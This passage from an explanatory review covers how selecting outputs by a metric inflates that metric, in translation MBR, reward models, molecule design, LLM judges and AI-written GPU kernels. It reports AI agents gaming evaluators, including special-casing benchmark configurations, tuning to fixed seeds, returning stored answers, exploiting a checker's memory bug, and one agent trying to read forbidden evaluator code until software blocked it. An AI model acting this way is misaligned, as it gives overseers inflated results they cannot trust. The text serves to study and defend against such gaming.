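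A translation model can produce many different translations of a sentence, and there are two common ways to choose among them with a metric. In *best-of-n reranking*, the model generates $n$ candidates, a metric that needs no reference scores each one, and the system outputs the highest. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding*, or MBR, uses a metric $u(h, y)$ that compares a translation $h$ with a reference $y$. No human reference exists for a new sentence, so the other candidates stand in for it. From the set of candidates $H$, the system chooses

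$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h, y).$$

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the translation that agrees best, on average, with the model's other candidates. If those candidates resemble what human translators would write, the choice should also agree well with a real reference. With 1,000 candidates per sentence, MBR needs a million comparisons, while reranking needs a thousand scores.

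Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested whether people also prefer what MBR selects. They generated 1,000 candidates for each sentence and chose among them with several metrics. Professional translators then marked the errors, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The baseline was beam search, the usual method, which looks for the translation to which the model assigns the highest probability. These are the results from English to German, with BLEURT measured against a human reference that MBR did not use:

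| Translation | BLEURT v0.2 (higher is better) | Experts' error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| A human translator | 75.6 | 0.388 |

Selecting by BLEURT significantly improved the translations according to experts, who assigned about 18% fewer error points, but it also inflated the BLEURT scores. BLEURT correctly ranked the human translation above the beam search output. However, it ranked the MBR output above the human translation, even though the human translation had less than a quarter as many error points as the MBR output.

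An unrelated metric can err in the other direction by missing a real improvement, as BLEU would have here. BLEU fell from 34.3 for beam search to 25.4 for the MBR output, because selecting by BLEURT favored less common wordings that share fewer words with the reference.

Selecting by a metric did not always help, however. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a translation model a quarter the size. BLEURT rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the professionals' rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Reranking the larger model's candidates with COMET-QE-21, a metric that needs no reference translation, raised the COMET-QE-21 score from 10.9 to 12.8 but lowered the human rating from 4.47 to 3.44. Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source sentence.

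Both failures involved poor candidates. A pool of 1,000 random samples contains some very bad translations, and a metric must score them all, even if its developers tested it mostly on competent ones. MBR offers some protection, since a candidate unrelated to the source will differ from most other candidates. Reranking has no such safeguard, so a single badly overrated sentence can win. BLEURT's developers anticipated part of the problem and added random sentence pairs to the training data for version 0.2, so that the metric would learn to recognise very bad translations.

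### When better candidates leave less to gain

Three years later, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found no general improvement from selecting by a single metric. They generated 128 candidates per sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model, and compared the selected translations with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step. For every reference-based metric, the translations that MBR selected using that metric also scored highest on it. Human raters judged 400 passages in each of six language pairs. They did not generally prefer the MBR translations to the greedy ones, and in four cases rated them significantly worse.

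The translation of one Chinese sentence shows how selecting by a metric can favor a wrong output. A customer has asked whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selection with either of two neural metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, produced a fluent English sentence in which the seller has run out of stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy, while the greedy translation had no accuracy errors and one minor fluency error. The wrong translation still had the better MetricX score, 0.259 against 0.659 for the greedy one (lower is better).

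Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency and style. Newer models already write fluently, so selection has less to improve, while the metrics' errors about meaning do as much harm as before. The formulas in Section 2 predict the same pattern for candidates that differ less in true quality. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the translation models, metrics and languages also differed from those in the earlier study.

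Kovacs and colleagues got better results with an ensemble of metrics, ranking the 128 candidates by each metric and choosing the one with the best average rank. Raters found the result significantly better than greedy decoding, and it was the best system in five of the six language pairs. Averaging helps to the extent that metrics make different mistakes. In the shipping example, two other metrics gave the out-of-stock translation a low score. Because only one rater judged each passage, we don't know how far raters would have agreed.

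### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) named the general problem *metric interference*, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to build or select a system and to evaluate it. Normally, a metric $\mathcal{M}$ scores an output $h(x)$ that was produced without it. Under interference, it scores $h(x; \mathcal{M}')$, an output that depends on $\mathcal{M}'$, which may be $\mathcal{M}$ itself or a metric with similar errors. They call the interference direct if the metric is used to choose among finished outputs, as in MBR, and indirect if it changes the model that produces them, as when developers use it to pick the training data.

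To study indirect interference, researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The others used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX, three neural metrics that need no reference translation. In English-to-Chinese translation, the model that scored best on each metric was the one trained on data selected with that metric, so which filter appeared best depended on the metric used for evaluation.

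Filtering itself probably helped. The CometKiwi-filtered model beat the random one on all nine metrics, including BLEU, where it scored 26.2 against 21.7, and metrics this different rarely agree by accident. The interference affects the comparison among the three filters more than the comparison between filtering and no filtering.

Direct interference distorted the scores much more. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidates per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and applied MBR with different metrics. These are some of their English-to-Chinese scores, where higher is better throughout:

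| Candidates selected by | COMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

When COMET was used for selection, it rose by 1.16 points, while BLEURT, chrF and BLEU all fell. According to a published conversion from metric differences to human preferences, people should prefer a system with such a lead more than 90% of the time, but the conversion comes from systems that had not used COMET. The falls in chrF and BLEU are weak evidence of harm, because BLEU also fell in Freitag's experiment, where experts saw an improvement. The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT was also unusual, since the neural metrics agreed in the other three language pairs.

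The system averages don't show where the distortion occurs, so Pombal and colleagues compared two kinds of improvement sentence by sentence. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter version, without selecting by any metric, COMET and chrF agreed for more than 70% of sentences on whether the translation had become better or worse. When they instead used COMET to select among the small model's candidates, agreement dropped to about 63%, and the two metrics disagreed on roughly a third of sentences. In sentences where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

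Human ratings showed the same shift in a test on English-to-Chinese translations from WMT's 2024 competition. The test compared GPT-4, which had not used COMET to select its outputs, with a 70-billion-parameter Tower system that had. Among translations that humans rated equally, Tower's had higher COMET scores. COMET had therefore lost some of its correlation with human judgement on the outputs it was used to select.

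### Why a related second metric may not help

The usual remedy is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. How well this works depends on the errors that the two have in common. In the invented example, the first metric overrates the top 1% of translations by 12 points. Suppose a second metric is equally accurate, and its errors have correlation $\rho$ with those of the first. It will overrate the same translations by $12\rho$ points on average:

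| Correlation between the errors | Second metric's average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| 1 | 83.3 | 71.3 |

A high correlation between the two metrics' scores doesn't prove that they share errors, because both are supposed to follow quality. Two metrics that each correlate with quality at 0.8 and have unrelated errors will still correlate with each other at 0.64. Shared errors would appear as correlation that remains after controlling for quality, and measuring that requires human ratings.

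Neural translation metrics appear to share errors. They have similar designs and training data, and Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations by BLEURT also distorted COMET scores, though less than selecting by COMET itself. Kovacs and colleagues found a more serious case with MetricX-QE. Human raters judged the translations it selected to be worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other neural metrics scored them higher. Agreement among related metrics is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than agreement among independent ones.

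The 2024 WMT competition had the same problem. A Tower system that selected its translations by COMET came first in all 11 language pairs in the organisers' automatic ranking, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them. The automatic ranking combined MetricX and a version of CometKiwi, not COMET itself, but all three are neural metrics of the same general type.

### How MintAdjust corrects an interfering metric

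Pombal and colleagues also proposed a correction, MintAdjust, which requires no human ratings. It replaces the inflated COMET score of each translation with the COMET score that one would expect from the translation's results on other metrics. It works in three steps:

1. Collect translations of the test sentences from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
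2. Train a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and chose chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX as inputs.
3. Apply the regression model to the system that did select by COMET, and use the predicted scores in place of the real ones.

If a selected translation has a COMET score of 92, but unselected translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 88, MintAdjust lowers the score to 88. The correction is incomplete to the extent that selecting by COMET has also inflated the other metrics.

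MintAdjust was tested on the WMT system that had used COMET to select its translations, to see how well each metric ranked that system against its competitors. The main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how strongly the metric and the human ratings support one system over another, and equals 1 when they match exactly.

| Metric | All competitors | High-quality competitors only |
|---|---|---|
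| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Switching to XCOMET or MetricX gave slightly worse rankings than keeping the compromised metric. MintAdjust came first on both measures, but its advantage over uncorrected COMET was only 0.0001 in the full comparison and 0.007 among the strong systems. It beat COMET in seven language pairs, tied in two and did worse in two. The largest loss was in English to Ukrainian, where accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.72. The evidence for the distortion is therefore much stronger than the evidence that MintAdjust corrects it.

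The researchers also tried MintAdjust with six sets of input metrics and three choices of training systems. The best combination, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other competitors, reached 0.8656. This is the highest of 18 results on the same test data, so it is a search score and probably too high.

### Proxy and gold reward models

Human ratings cost too much to collect for every level of selection, so it is hard to trace how quality changes as a search gets longer. Gao and colleagues addressed this problem for reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They replaced the human raters with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true quality. Smaller *proxy* reward models learned from pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. The search used only the proxy's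 score, while the researchers could check the gold score at any point.

Gao and colleagues selected the answer with the best proxy score from up to 60,000 candidates per prompt. In separate experiments, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to raise the proxy score. In both, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Regression to the mean from independent normal errors cannot make the gold score fall, so they attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

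For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model ordinarily produces. The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected and ordinary answers, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The researchers interpret a smaller $\alpha$ as a sign that the proxy's score is partly noise, and a larger $\beta$ as a sign that the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, where the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, and its value there is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$.

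With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 candidates. It falls only to 1.16 at 60,000 candidates because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. The researchers chose the form of the curve from searches of up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the search of 60,000 to test it, and the curve successfully predicted the result.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage from over-selection. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want, an important limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

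In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and asked how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

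Their theory starts from the problem in Section 2, picking the highest of many random draws. Suppose the true quality of each possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and nothing is known about the rest. Even a perfect use of the data can then do no better than find the best of those $2M$ answers, which on average is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln 2M}$ above the mean, by the same bound that Section 2 gave for $e_n$. Allowing for the case where no compared answer suits the prompt, and limiting the divergence from the original model to $K$, they proved that

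$$\text{real gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, further selection cannot raise the limit on the real gain.

In the experiments, the highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. That quantity increases by only 40% as $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, so 500 times as much data yields a modest improvement. For the smallest proxy, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation between models, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. However, a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results do not show that the square root is needed. The results for the larger proxies favour it more clearly.

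The theory's assumption is also unrealistic, because real reward models can generalize from answers they have seen to answers they have not. The highest gold score comes from trying many values of $n$ on the same 128 prompts and using the gold model to pick the best. Someone with only the proxy cannot find that peak, so the reported gains are upper estimates of what selection would achieve in practice. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

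### Control scores for generated molecules

Chemists face a version of this problem when a program designs molecules by searching for ones that a classifier scores highly. The classifier is trained on laboratory results to predict whether a molecule will act on a disease target. In 2019, Renz and colleagues checked generated molecules using *control scores*, which require no new experiments. The evaluator trains additional classifiers that are not used in the search and compares their predictions with those of the classifier that guided it.

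Two kinds of control classifier separate two causes of inflated scores. A classifier trained on the same data with a different seed exposes molecules that score well because of accidents in a single training run. A classifier trained on different molecules also exposes those that score well because of peculiarities in the original training data. If all the classifiers misjudge a class of molecules in the same way, no control score will reveal it. One neural translation metric cannot reliably check another for the same reason.

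A high predicted score also doesn't measure whether anyone can make the molecule. *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models* (2020) checks this with ASKCOS, a program that looks for a series of reactions that would produce a given molecule. Researchers can use such a program to filter molecules after the search, or they can add a faster estimate of difficulty to the search score, such as a neural network's rating of how complex the synthesis would be. The search can then exploit this estimate, so the evaluator needs the separate program to find out whether the molecules have become easier to make or have only received better ratings.

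ASKCOS also makes mistakes. In the paper's test, it found routes for only 68.3% of molecules from ChEMBL, a database that consists largely of compounds chemists have already made. A rejected molecule may therefore still be possible to make, and an independent measure needs checking against known cases before anyone treats its results as correct.

### Language-model judges that select and grade

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, both to choose the best of several outputs and to grade the result. Pombal and colleagues tested two judges on Chinese-to-English translation: Prometheus 2, a general-purpose grading model, and InstructScore, built to assess generated text. Each judge selected translations by MBR, and both judges then graded the results.

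| Translations selected by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (greedy decoding) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Higher is better in every column. The Prometheus 2 grade rose by 0.52 when Prometheus 2 selected the translations, but by only 0.12 when InstructScore did. The InstructScore grade rose by 1.21 when InstructScore selected them and by 0.08 when Prometheus 2 did. Each judge's grade therefore rose less than a quarter as much when the other judge did the selecting, and COMET and chrF fell in both cases. People did not rate these translations, so the experiment cannot determine whether they were worse. It does show that most of each judge's reported gain depended on which judge did the grading.

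Judges may also favour particular authors. Pombal and colleagues cite several 2024 studies in which language models tended to favour outputs from their own model family. This preference exists before any selection and biases even a single comparison. When the same judge chooses among answers from several models and then grades the winner, the preference affects both the choice and the grade. Models that judge robot behaviour from video can have similar stable preferences, and defective test code can pass the same wrong program every time.

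Grading the winning answer again with the same judge removes only part of the inflation in its score, because a judge's error has a random part, which changes with each grading, and a stable part. In the invented example, the error of 7.5 points could combine a random part of 4.5 points and a stable part of 6 ($4.5^2 + 6^2 = 7.5^2$). When the judge selects the best of eight answers, the winning score is 67.8 on average, a fresh grading by the same judge gives 65.5, and the answer's true quality is 61.4. The second grading therefore removes 2.3 points of the inflation and leaves 4.1.

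## When the search adapts to what the evaluator exposes

A search that writes programs can fit its evaluator more closely than one that picks translations or settings, because a program can treat each test case differently. This problem appeared early in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, including at least one that the program fails. It tries many small edits and accepts one that makes the program pass every test. Early evaluations also counted passing those same tests as proof that the repair was correct.

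In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined patches that three repair tools had reported as successes. Most of the patches failed even the tests that had guided the search, because the code that ran those tests had errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting functionality can make a failing test pass if, for example, the test only requires that the program not crash. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

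*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) graded patches from two repair tools with tests that the tools had not used. The patches were unlikely to raise the share of these tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most tests, a patch was as likely to break one as to fix one. More thorough tests during the search led to better patches. Novice programmers also overfitted to the tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

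A program can gain score without gaining quality in several ways. In *ordinary fitting*, the search settles on a general method that happens to suit the visible cases, such as a noise filter whose settings are right for the five signals in the test. In *special-casing*, the program contains code that works well only on known cases. The excess score from either is instance fit, and it disappears on new cases. An *evaluator bug* scores a wrong result as correct, as the faulty test scripts did for the repair tools. The excess score is then an instrument gap, which can persist on new cases because the same faulty code grades them.

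Nobody has to intend any of this. If a shortcut raises the score more than a real improvement does, the search keeps the shortcut.

### Letting the search read its evaluator

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures what a search gains from reading its evaluator's source code. It studies program evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an evaluator scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. The task was to write a filter that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator ran each filter on five fixed signals and combined five measures, including smoothness and tracking error, into one score.

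The researchers compared their own system, EvoTrias, with one-agent and four-agent versions of CORAL, an existing system built on coding agents. In the exposed setting, the instructions pointed the agents to the evaluator's source code. In the protected setting, the instructions forbade reading it and software blocked any attempt. The researchers ran each of these three configurations three times in each setting.

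The researchers then scored the final programs on the original signals and on two new sets. One set had 25 signals from the same five families, with new parameters. The other had 20 signals from ten families, half of them new, with a wider range of lengths and kinds of noise.

| System | Evaluator's source | Original signals | New signals, same families | New signal and noise distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
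| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised scores on the original signals by 0.093 on average. The advantage shrank to 0.052 on new signals from the same families and to 0.009 on the new distributions. The exposed programs' average fell from 0.795 on the original signals to 0.712 on the new distributions. The protected programs averaged about 0.70 on all three sets, so harder test signals don't explain the decline.

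The results behind the 0.009 average differ by system. CORAL with one agent kept a gain of 0.066, while CORAL with four agents and EvoTrias each lost 0.020. Three runs per configuration are too few to establish losses of that size. Elsewhere in the paper, three more runs of EvoTrias, apparently with the same protected settings, averaged 0.760 on the original signals instead of 0.733, a difference larger than either loss. The shrinking advantage is better supported because it appears in all three systems.

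One exposed CORAL program special-cased the evaluator's signals by guessing which of the five families each came from and applying a filter tuned for that family. According to its comments, the settings had been tuned to the evaluator's fixed seeds. The program barely smoothed signals shorter than any in the evaluator. It scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on new signals from the same families and 0.688 on the new distributions, which included some of these shorter signals.

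An agent can also make legitimate use of the evaluator's source code. The code defines the task and gives the exact scoring rule, so the agent can learn how the evaluator trades smoothness against accuracy and design a filter accordingly. That knowledge applies to any signal, which may explain why CORAL with one agent, which had the lowest protected scores, kept half of its gain on the new distributions.

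However, some of that gain may not come from better filtering. The CORAL program above also adjusted the end of its output to cancel one of the error terms. Testing on new signals cannot reveal this adjustment, because it does not depend on the signal and all three sets of signals used the same scoring code. The held-out sets therefore measure how much of the gain carries over to other signals, but not how much of it comes from better filtering.

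Ai and colleagues repeated the comparison on the task of finding the best arrangement of 26 circles in a square, and exposure changed the score by less than 1%. The evaluator's case is the only one in this task, so the answer doesn't need to generalise to others.

### GPU kernels on configurations the search never measured

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a Fourier transform, on a graphics processor. It has to work for many *configurations* (input sizes and other parameters), but a search can time it on only a few. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found that 16 (30%) of the 53 kernels that a search had made faster did not keep the speedup on a configuration outside the search.

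The experiment used two suites of tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up working kernels for an Apple processor. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model saw the best kernel so far and its results on every measured configuration, and then wrote a revision. The revision replaced the best kernel if its score was higher. For a kernel $k$ measured on $n$ configurations, usually three, the score was

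$$S(k) = \left(\prod_{c=1}^{n} f(k,c)\right)^{1/n} \prod_{c=1}^{n} \chi(k,c).$$

Here $f(k,c)$ is the kernel's speed on configuration $c$ as a fraction of what the hardware could achieve, and $\chi(k,c)$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. One wrong output therefore makes the whole score zero. After the search, Gallego tested the winning kernel once on a held-out configuration with a different size, parameter or distribution of data. No prompt asked the models to exploit the benchmark, and the task descriptions required kernels that worked for any parameters.

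Since the score is a geometric mean, a large gain on one configuration can offset losses on others. In a simulation of magnetism, Opus's winning kernel was 4% slower than the original on two of the three measured grid sizes. Its score still rose by 13%, which implies the kernel was about 57% faster on the smallest grid. It was 6% slower than the original on the held-out grid.

Gallego counted a gain of at least 5% as a win and required the same gain on the held-out configuration. Of the 16 kernels that fell short there, ten were slower than the original kernel, four ran at about the original speed, and two gave wrong answers. The other 37 met the threshold, some with very large gains.

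### Four failure modes

Gallego sorted the failures by cause. The table also includes four of the kernels that passed the held-out test, because they contained code written specifically for that test.

| Cause | Kernels | Example: speed-up in the search | Same kernel, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tuned for the measured configurations, slow elsewhere | 9 failed | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| B. Wrong in code that the search never ran | 2 failed | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
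| C. Written for a held-out configuration that the task description disclosed | 4 passed | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| D. Method suited to the statistics of the measured cases | 3 failed | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Benign: no room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 failed | 1.40× | 1.01× |

The example for mode A is a step in a cryptographic proof. Every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2, so Opus wrote a fast path for that degree, which it described as "the benchmark case". The general code still gave correct answers for degree 3, but more slowly than the original. In another mode A failure, a Fourier transform by GPT-5.5 went from 2.95× in the search to 0.23× on a larger cube of data. The larger size was not unusually hard. *Metal-Sci* (2026), an earlier paper on the scientific suite, reports that the other two models' kernels reached 42% and 45% of the hardware's limit at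 that size, while GPT-5.5's reached 8.5%.

Mode A can occur without a test for a known configuration. Opus rewrote a multiplication routine that each thread of the kernel used three times in the measured mode. The held-out mode used it fifteen times, which exhausted the processor's fast storage and slowed the kernel to 0.34× its original speed. Opus never mentioned the held-out mode in its reasoning, and a reviewer who searched the kernel for suspicious conditions would have found none.

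In the mode B example, Gemini wrote code for a second number system but got a constant wrong. None of the measured configurations used that number system, so the error did not affect the score. The other mode B kernel handled 8, 16 and 32 dimensions but failed at 24.

Mode D is ordinary overfitting. One task adds points into many buckets, and the data used for scoring spread them evenly. Gemini's kernel was fast on evenly spread points, but when the held-out data sent about 38% of the points to a single bucket, the additions had to wait for one another. The kernel contained no code to recognise the benchmark.

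Gallego's distinction between gaming and overfitting therefore depends on what the kernel does, not on intent. Gallego counts a kernel as gamed if its behaviour depends on which configuration it is running, and as overfit if it uses a general method that merely suits the measured cases. Of the 16 failures, 11 were gamed (A and B), three were overfit and two were benign. The benign failures affect how to interpret the 30%, because on those two held-out configurations the original kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit, so even an excellent kernel would have "failed".

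The boundaries between modes are less certain than the counts make them look. A language model assigned the grades, and a second model that graded the same kernels without seeing those grades agreed on 15 of 21. The second model put two of the mode A kernels, including the multiplication routine, under mode D, and judged two of the mode D slowdowns to be noise. Gallego required every grade to cite specific code or measurements, so other researchers can check the grades.

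The 30% is also rough. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% interval of about 20% to 44%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the three models worked on the same tasks. Gallego ran each search only once, on a single type of processor, except for three that were repeated with Opus. In one repeat, a sound winner came out much as before. In another, the proof kernel again fell to 0.89× on the held-out configuration, but this time because Opus had tuned the arithmetic of the measured number system. The third, on the multiplication routine, produced no faster kernel. Whether a search finds a shortcut, and which one it finds, can therefore change from run to run.

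### When the task description gives away the hidden case

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions mentioned the held-out configuration by mistake. All four mode C kernels contained code for that configuration, so they passed a test that no longer measured generalisation. Gallego then reran these three tasks with all three models, once with the original descriptions and once with that mention removed.

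With the disclosure, four of the nine winners contained code specifically for the hidden configuration, and none of those four did without the disclosure. But the number of winners that passed the held-out test rose only from seven to eight. In most cases, the special code was unnecessary because a general kernel was just as fast on the hidden configuration.

The clearest exception was GPT-5.5 on a lattice-based cryptography task, where its kernel's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31× to 0.68× without the disclosure. Gallego takes this as evidence that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. On the same task, however, Gemini went from 0.54× to 2.17× without the disclosure, and Opus went from wrong answers to 2.29×. Each condition had only one run, so these changes could all be variation between runs. The experiment gives good evidence that disclosure leads models to write code for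 the hidden case, but little about how much that inflates the held-out result.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into GPU kernels and then evolve faster versions. The company reported that the system translated more than 90% of operations successfully and beat PyTorch's own implementation on about 75%. It claimed speed-ups of up to 381 and 147 times for two operations.

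*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that third-party analysis of the published kernels failed to verify the speed-ups. Sakana AI then posted a correction, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), which credited a reader with identifying that the system had found a way to "cheat". In a number of cases, a memory fault in the evaluation code had let kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel that skips its calculation can be extremely fast, so a search that selects for speed favors such kernels.

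This was an evaluator bug, and testing more input sizes alone would not have fixed it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes related failures on KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana AI had used. Some kernels did nothing and still passed because the checker read its answer from reused memory. Others called an existing library routine instead of the new code they were supposed to contain.

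Sakana AI later replaced its evaluation with robust-kbench, a benchmark that checks speed and correctness in more varied scenarios. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces the benchmark, acknowledges that existing kernel benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions. It also adds language models that try to identify incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. The summary of results now claims kernels that outperform PyTorch "for practical applications" and gives no speedup multiples like 381. Because the language models also guide the search, a kernel that fools them is more likely to survive, so the hardware tests are still necessary.

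### Hidden cases, closed evaluators and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on cases the search did not use, but a hidden case only helps if the model cannot guess it. If no value of a hidden parameter has a probability greater than $\mu$, a program with special code for $L$ values will match the hidden one with a probability of at most $L\mu$. For example, if the hidden parameter is one of 100,000 equally likely sizes, special code for ten of them has a 0.01% chance of matching. If it is one of three settings in a published standard, a program with a branch for each setting will always match.

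Gallego proves a related limit on how much a search can inflate its score by recognising specific configurations. If it measures candidates on $N$ configurations drawn at random, and special code can move the score on a configuration by at most $\sigma$ in either direction, then

$$\text{average inflation} \;\le\; 2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}.$$

Spreading the possible values more widely reduces $\mu$ and therefore the limit. In practice, this favours unusual sizes. Two of the GPT-5.5 kernels had fast paths for power-of-two grids, and the held-out tests exposed these paths only because the test grids measured 192 and 1,536 on a side, neither of which is a power of two.

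The limit does not apply to a kernel that responds to a range of sizes or, as in mode D, suits a certain distribution of data. Catching such kernels requires inputs with different statistics, so *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests kernels on four hidden input distributions. Results also vary with hardware. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), the share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on one type of GPU to 76% on another, so a speed-up measured on a single type is weak evidence of a speed-up on the others.

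Hidden test cases also stop being held out once the search receives their results. *KernelBench-Verified* warns that a model told which hidden tests it failed could adjust its kernel to those tests without fixing the underlying fault. Section 6 covers the same problem in agents that receive test scores on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes a tool that avoids this by testing kernels on new input shapes after the search has finished and keeping those shapes out of the shared code. But the tool does not run automatically, so it helps only if developers remember to run it.

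Keeping the search out of the evaluator takes more than an instruction. In one of Ai and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to open the evaluator's source code although its prompt forbade this, and only a software barrier stopped it. Their system also reads each score directly from the evaluator's result file, so an agent cannot report a false one. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents that could see the whole codebase produced kernels that returned stored answers after the first run, and that the developers had to add a rule against this.

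Rules about code are easy to satisfy without changing the outcome. In Gallego's proof task, kernels were not allowed to fix configuration values in advance. Opus's kernel met this rule by reading the degree at runtime, then switching to the fast path if the degree was 2.

A closed evaluator doesn't prevent fitting either. It seems to have worked well on the noise-filtering task, since the protected programs did about as well on new signals as on the original five. But the kernels in Gallego's experiment adapted to the measured configurations without needing to read the evaluator, because the models received separate results for each configuration and the kernels could read the configuration's parameters as they ran.

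The held-out test should measure everything that the search score measured. Correctness checks on the held-out configurations caught both mode B kernels, which had given perfect answers during the search. Those checks would have missed all nine mode A kernels, which gave correct answers on the held-out configurations. Only timing showed that eight of the nine ran slower than the original and that the ninth was barely faster.

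Even when a test uses fresh cases for both speed and correctness, its result depends on the code that decides whether an answer is correct. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that KernelBench accepted any output within a fixed distance of the right answer. On four of the 60 problems examined, at the lower of two numerical precisions, the right answers were smaller than that distance, so an output of all zeros passed. Two kernels in the paper's own results had passed because of this, one with a recorded speed-up of 1.74×. They would have passed again on new inputs with equally small answers, but a checker that measured error relative to the size of the answer would have rejected them.

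## How to separate selection from assessment

To get a final result that selection has not inflated, the evaluator divides the seeds and test cases before the search begins and saves some of them for a single test of the winner. For a search over reward functions, the procedure has eight steps:

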